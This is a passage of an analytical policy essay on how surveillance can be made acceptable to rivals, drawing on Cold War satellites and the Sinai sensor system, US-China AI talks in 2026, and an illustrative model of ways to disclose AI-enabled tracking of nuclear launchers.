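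### How Moscow came to accept satellites

The Soviet Union at first objected to American reconnaissance satellites, much as it had to the U-2. In June 1962, it proposed a United Nations declaration condemning the use of satellites to gather intelligence over foreign countries. Its position was weak, because Sputnik had flown over other countries without permission in 1957 and its own first successful photographic satellite had flown in April 1962. It dropped the demand in 1963, as its own programme grew. The United States made this easier by saying almost nothing in public about what its satellites did.

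In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement freezing their numbers of long-range missile launchers. In both, each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", a phrase that covered satellites without naming them. Each also promised not to deliberately hide its forces in ways that would prevent the other from checking compliance.

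The agreements also gave the two sides a private commission where they could ask about what they had seen. According to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance's 1978 report to Congress, the United States noticed in 1973 that the Soviet Union was building a new type of silo, which might have been for extra missiles. Soviet officials explained that the silos were launch control centres, and American intelligence eventually agreed. The Soviet Union complained about the shelters that American crews put over silos during construction work, and the United States made the shelters smaller.

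President Carter publicly acknowledged photographic reconnaissance satellites on 1 October 1978, calling them "an important stabilizing factor in world affairs". Moscow already knew about the satellites, and earlier that year a former CIA employee had sold Soviet agents the manual for the newest American model. Carter mainly needed to convince Americans that the United States could check Soviet compliance with a future arms agreement.

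Moscow's acceptance had limits, and in 1976 it resumed testing a weapon for destroying satellites. American planners also used satellite pictures for a purpose not in the treaties, choosing targets in the Soviet Union. But most satellites in 1972 sent their film back in capsules, which could take days or weeks. Their pictures were good for counting silos but nearly useless for aiming at a moving launcher. By then, the Soviet Union also had about 1,500 long-range missiles on land and more in submarines. It could retaliate even if the Americans knew where every silo was, which it could not have done in 1961.

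### Sensors in the Sinai

In October 1973, Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel. Israeli intelligence had seen Egyptian troops gathering but thought they were on exercise. Under an agreement signed in September 1975, Israel withdrew from the Mitla and Giddi passes, the main routes for tanks through the mountains of western Sinai. Each country wanted to know if the other's forces entered the passes.

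Egypt and Israel each had a surveillance station in the buffer zone between their armies. Up to 200 American civilians ran watch stations and fields of sensors around the passes. The sensors picked up vibrations, sounds or heat from people and vehicles, and the Americans looked for the cause. They had to tell Egypt, Israel and the UN force in the zone immediately about any movement of armed forces into the passes, or any preparations for it. They also checked that the Egyptian and Israeli stations were used only for surveillance. American aircraft photographed the area, and both governments received the results.

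The system monitored the passes from February 1976 until early 1980, when Israel withdrew further under its peace treaty with Egypt. Most of the violations it reported were minor. It could not have stopped an invasion, but each side knew the other would get the same warning at the same time.

### What made the difference

| | U-2 flights, 1956–60 | Satellites by 1972 | Sinai, 1976–80 |
|---|---|---|---|
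| Both sides had the capability | No | Yes | Yes, with their own stations and equal access to American reports |
| Limited purpose | No | In the treaties, but not in practice | Yes |
| Shared findings | No | Only when one side raised a concern | Yes |
| Neutral operator | No | No | Mostly |
| What surveillance exposed | Bases and weapons that were few and poorly protected | Mainly fixed silos, in a force that could survive an attack | Troops entering an area where neither army was allowed |

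The satellite case shows that a rival can accept surveillance without a neutral operator or regular sharing. Moscow had a reason to protect everyone's satellites because it had its own, but it probably mattered as much that the pictures no longer threatened its ability to retaliate (the last row of the table).

The Sinai system reassured both sides in large part because its purpose was limited. A sensor in a mountain pass could warn Israel of approaching Egyptian tanks, but it couldn't help Israel bomb an air base near Cairo. Sharing the findings let both governments see that neither was getting a secret advantage, and having Americans operate the system meant neither had to trust the other's reports. The operator didn't have to be neutral, since the United States was Israel's main arms supplier. It's impossible to say how much each feature contributed, because the system combined them and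 both governments already wanted the agreement to last.

These cases offer only partial guidance for AI-enabled sensing. If A and B could track each other's mobile launchers, each might gain by striking first, which could make the crisis worse. CSIS also warns that modern surveillance is fast and precise but lacks firebreaks that might slow a crisis down. A government could limit its software to counting the launchers that leave a garrison, without tracking them afterwards, but its rival could not know whether an unrestricted copy was running elsewhere.

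Sharing findings is more practical. A third country could use commercial satellite images to watch agreed garrisons and tell both governments when launchers left. This might prevent a false alarm, but B would still know what A's own software can do.

### Proposals for demonstrating restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026), Patell and Guest consider a more extreme version of the problem, in which only the United States has AI that outperforms humans at most intellectual tasks, and ask how it could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival. A promise that seems credible today may not be worth keeping once the United States is much stronger. They cite Schelling's paradox that a state may be able to restrain a rival only if it can limit its own choices.

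In their model, some expensive gestures don't help because the money is gone whether or not the government attacks. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 10 by using its advantage. If it would lose 6 in reputation by breaking its promise, it still gains 4 by attacking. A penalty of 12 would deter it. But if it instead spends 12 in advance on a gesture of goodwill, it ends up at −2 if it attacks and −12 if it doesn't, so it attacks. An aggressive government would therefore be willing to pay for the gesture to keep its rival from acting until it was ready.

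This result depends on the stronger state being able to attack at almost no risk. A state that can find most of a rival's launchers cannot do that, because the ones it misses can still fire. Reputation and expensive gestures may therefore do more to make a promise not to attack believable when a state's advantage comes from AI-enabled sensing than when it has the overwhelming advantage assumed in the model.

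Some of the proposals would change American institutions. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, but the requirement would need to cover short operations. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week, and an AI-enabled strike might be over sooner. The Pentagon could also stop using an exemption that lets it tell only a handful of people in Congress about its most secret programmes. It could promise to use AI-derived weapons from such programmes only in response to aggression.

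Other proposals would constrain the technology itself:

- **Escrow.** The United States would keep many of its AI chips in another country, which could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.
- **Active shields.** Weapons would be built so that they could be used only after an enemy attack.
- **Geofencing.** A weapon would disable itself if it entered a forbidden area, such as the rival's airspace.
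- **Automatic degradation.** A first strike would trigger the loss of important American assets, such as power to military data centres.

Patell and Guest describe these ideas as speculative and far outside current policy. Geofencing is simpler than a general ban on first strikes because a weapon only has to detect its own location, whereas an active shield has to detect whether an attack has happened, and either side might try to fool it. B would also need to know that all of A's weapons had the same limits.

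Verifying limits on software is harder still, because B would have to confirm that the systems it knows about work as A says and that A has no others. B is therefore more likely to believe A if A limits the weapons that would use the coordinates. For example, A could keep its bombers out of range and in view of B's own satellites.

Patell and Guest warn that some restraint measures could advertise new weapons. New rules for secret AI programmes might suggest that such weapons are on the way, and changes to the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons might suggest it knows something about AI that others don't. They think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, since a change of rules is weak evidence of a decisive advantage. The evidence would be much stronger if, during a crisis, A announced special limits on a programme for finding mobile launchers. General limits on surveillance and targeting,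 adopted in peacetime, would be safer.

Rivals don't need to be completely reassured, according to Patell and Guest. If they are unsure whether the United States will gain such an advantage or would misuse it, a modest increase in confidence may be enough to stop them from attacking. In the earlier example, B likewise needed only to believe that the risk after complying was below 40 percent.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

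The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". In a November speech reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

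The channel seems to be for accidents. Each country would warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Nothing suggests that A would use it to tell B about a launcher. Both governments had promised another round of the dialogue by the end of November, but there seems to be no public report that it took place.

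Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the new understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement might ease fears that software will start a war by itself, but a human can still order an attack on targets that software has found.

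The two militaries have more relevant channels. In September, they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reported that their crisis communications working group met in Washington on 2–3 November and discussed additional channels. Neither that report nor the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026), mentions the memorandum being signed. Later that month, officials met in Shanghai to review rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026).

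CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* cites analysts who think such working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. They can help only if both sides use them during a dispute. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

A 1971 agreement comes closer to what a surveillance crisis would need. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their missile warning systems detected unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. The United States and China could make a similar promise about unexplained movements of nuclear launchers. Each would have to accept that notifying the other would reveal something about what it can see.

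### One capability, four disclosures

Suppose A and B are in a crisis over an island that B's troops have occupied. B has dispersed its nuclear missile launchers, and A's software can find most of them on any given day. A could reveal this ability by boasting publicly, warning B privately, sharing a picture of one launcher that has moved by accident, or giving a demonstration alongside a build-up of its own forces. The table uses invented numbers to show how B might interpret each. As before, B would lose 100 by being hit first and 60 by striking first.

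| Disclosure | Cost of complying | Risk of attack if B refuses | Risk of attack if B complies | Total loss from refusing | Total loss from complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public boast | 35 | 30% | 20% | 30 | 55 |
| Private warning | 20 | 70% | 15% | 70 | 35 |
| Shared picture | 1 | 15% | 5% | 15 | 6 |
| Demonstration beside a build-up | 20 | 85% | 60% | 85 | 80 |

If A's president boasts on television that B's missiles have nowhere to hide, B will probably treat it as a bluff or a message to voters. Complying would also be humiliating, so B keeps its troops on the island. B would take the boast much more seriously if its launcher crews had already reported drones overhead. If that raised the two risks to 65 and 50 percent, striking first would become B's best choice.

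A private warning is more likely to work. A's envoy shows B the positions of ten of B's launchers, asks B to withdraw from the island and promises not to attack if it does. B can check the positions and leave without admitting why. But if A also demands that the launchers return to their garrisons, B may suspect that A is gathering its targets in one place. If the risk of attack after complying rises to 45 percent, B's expected loss from complying is 65, and B does better by striking first.

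The picture is the most reassuring disclosure. One of B's launchers has taken a wrong turn and is heading for the border. A sends B the picture, says it assumes this is a mistake and asks B to call the crew back. B learns that A can see at least one launcher, but also that A treated the movement as a mistake when it could have used it as an excuse to attack. As in the Sinai, sharing the information helps both sides avoid something neither wants. The picture would not reassure B if the movement had been deliberate. If B had secretly ordered the launcher to a new hiding place, it would learn from the picture that its plan for protecting its forces had failed.

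In the last case, A flies drones over one hiding place after another while its bombers arrive at nearby bases. B sees a rehearsal for an attack and doubts that leaving the island would prevent it, so striking first looks like its best option. B might conclude otherwise if the bombers were visibly leaving when the drones appeared. If their departure cut the risk of attack after complying to 25 percent, B's expected loss from complying would be 45, and it would have a reason to withdraw.

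A nuclear-armed rival might have much more to lose by striking first than B does in this example. If B expected to lose 90 because A's submarines would retaliate, complying would be its least bad choice even after the demonstration. But B would still think an attack more likely than not, and might let its launcher crews fire without waiting for orders.
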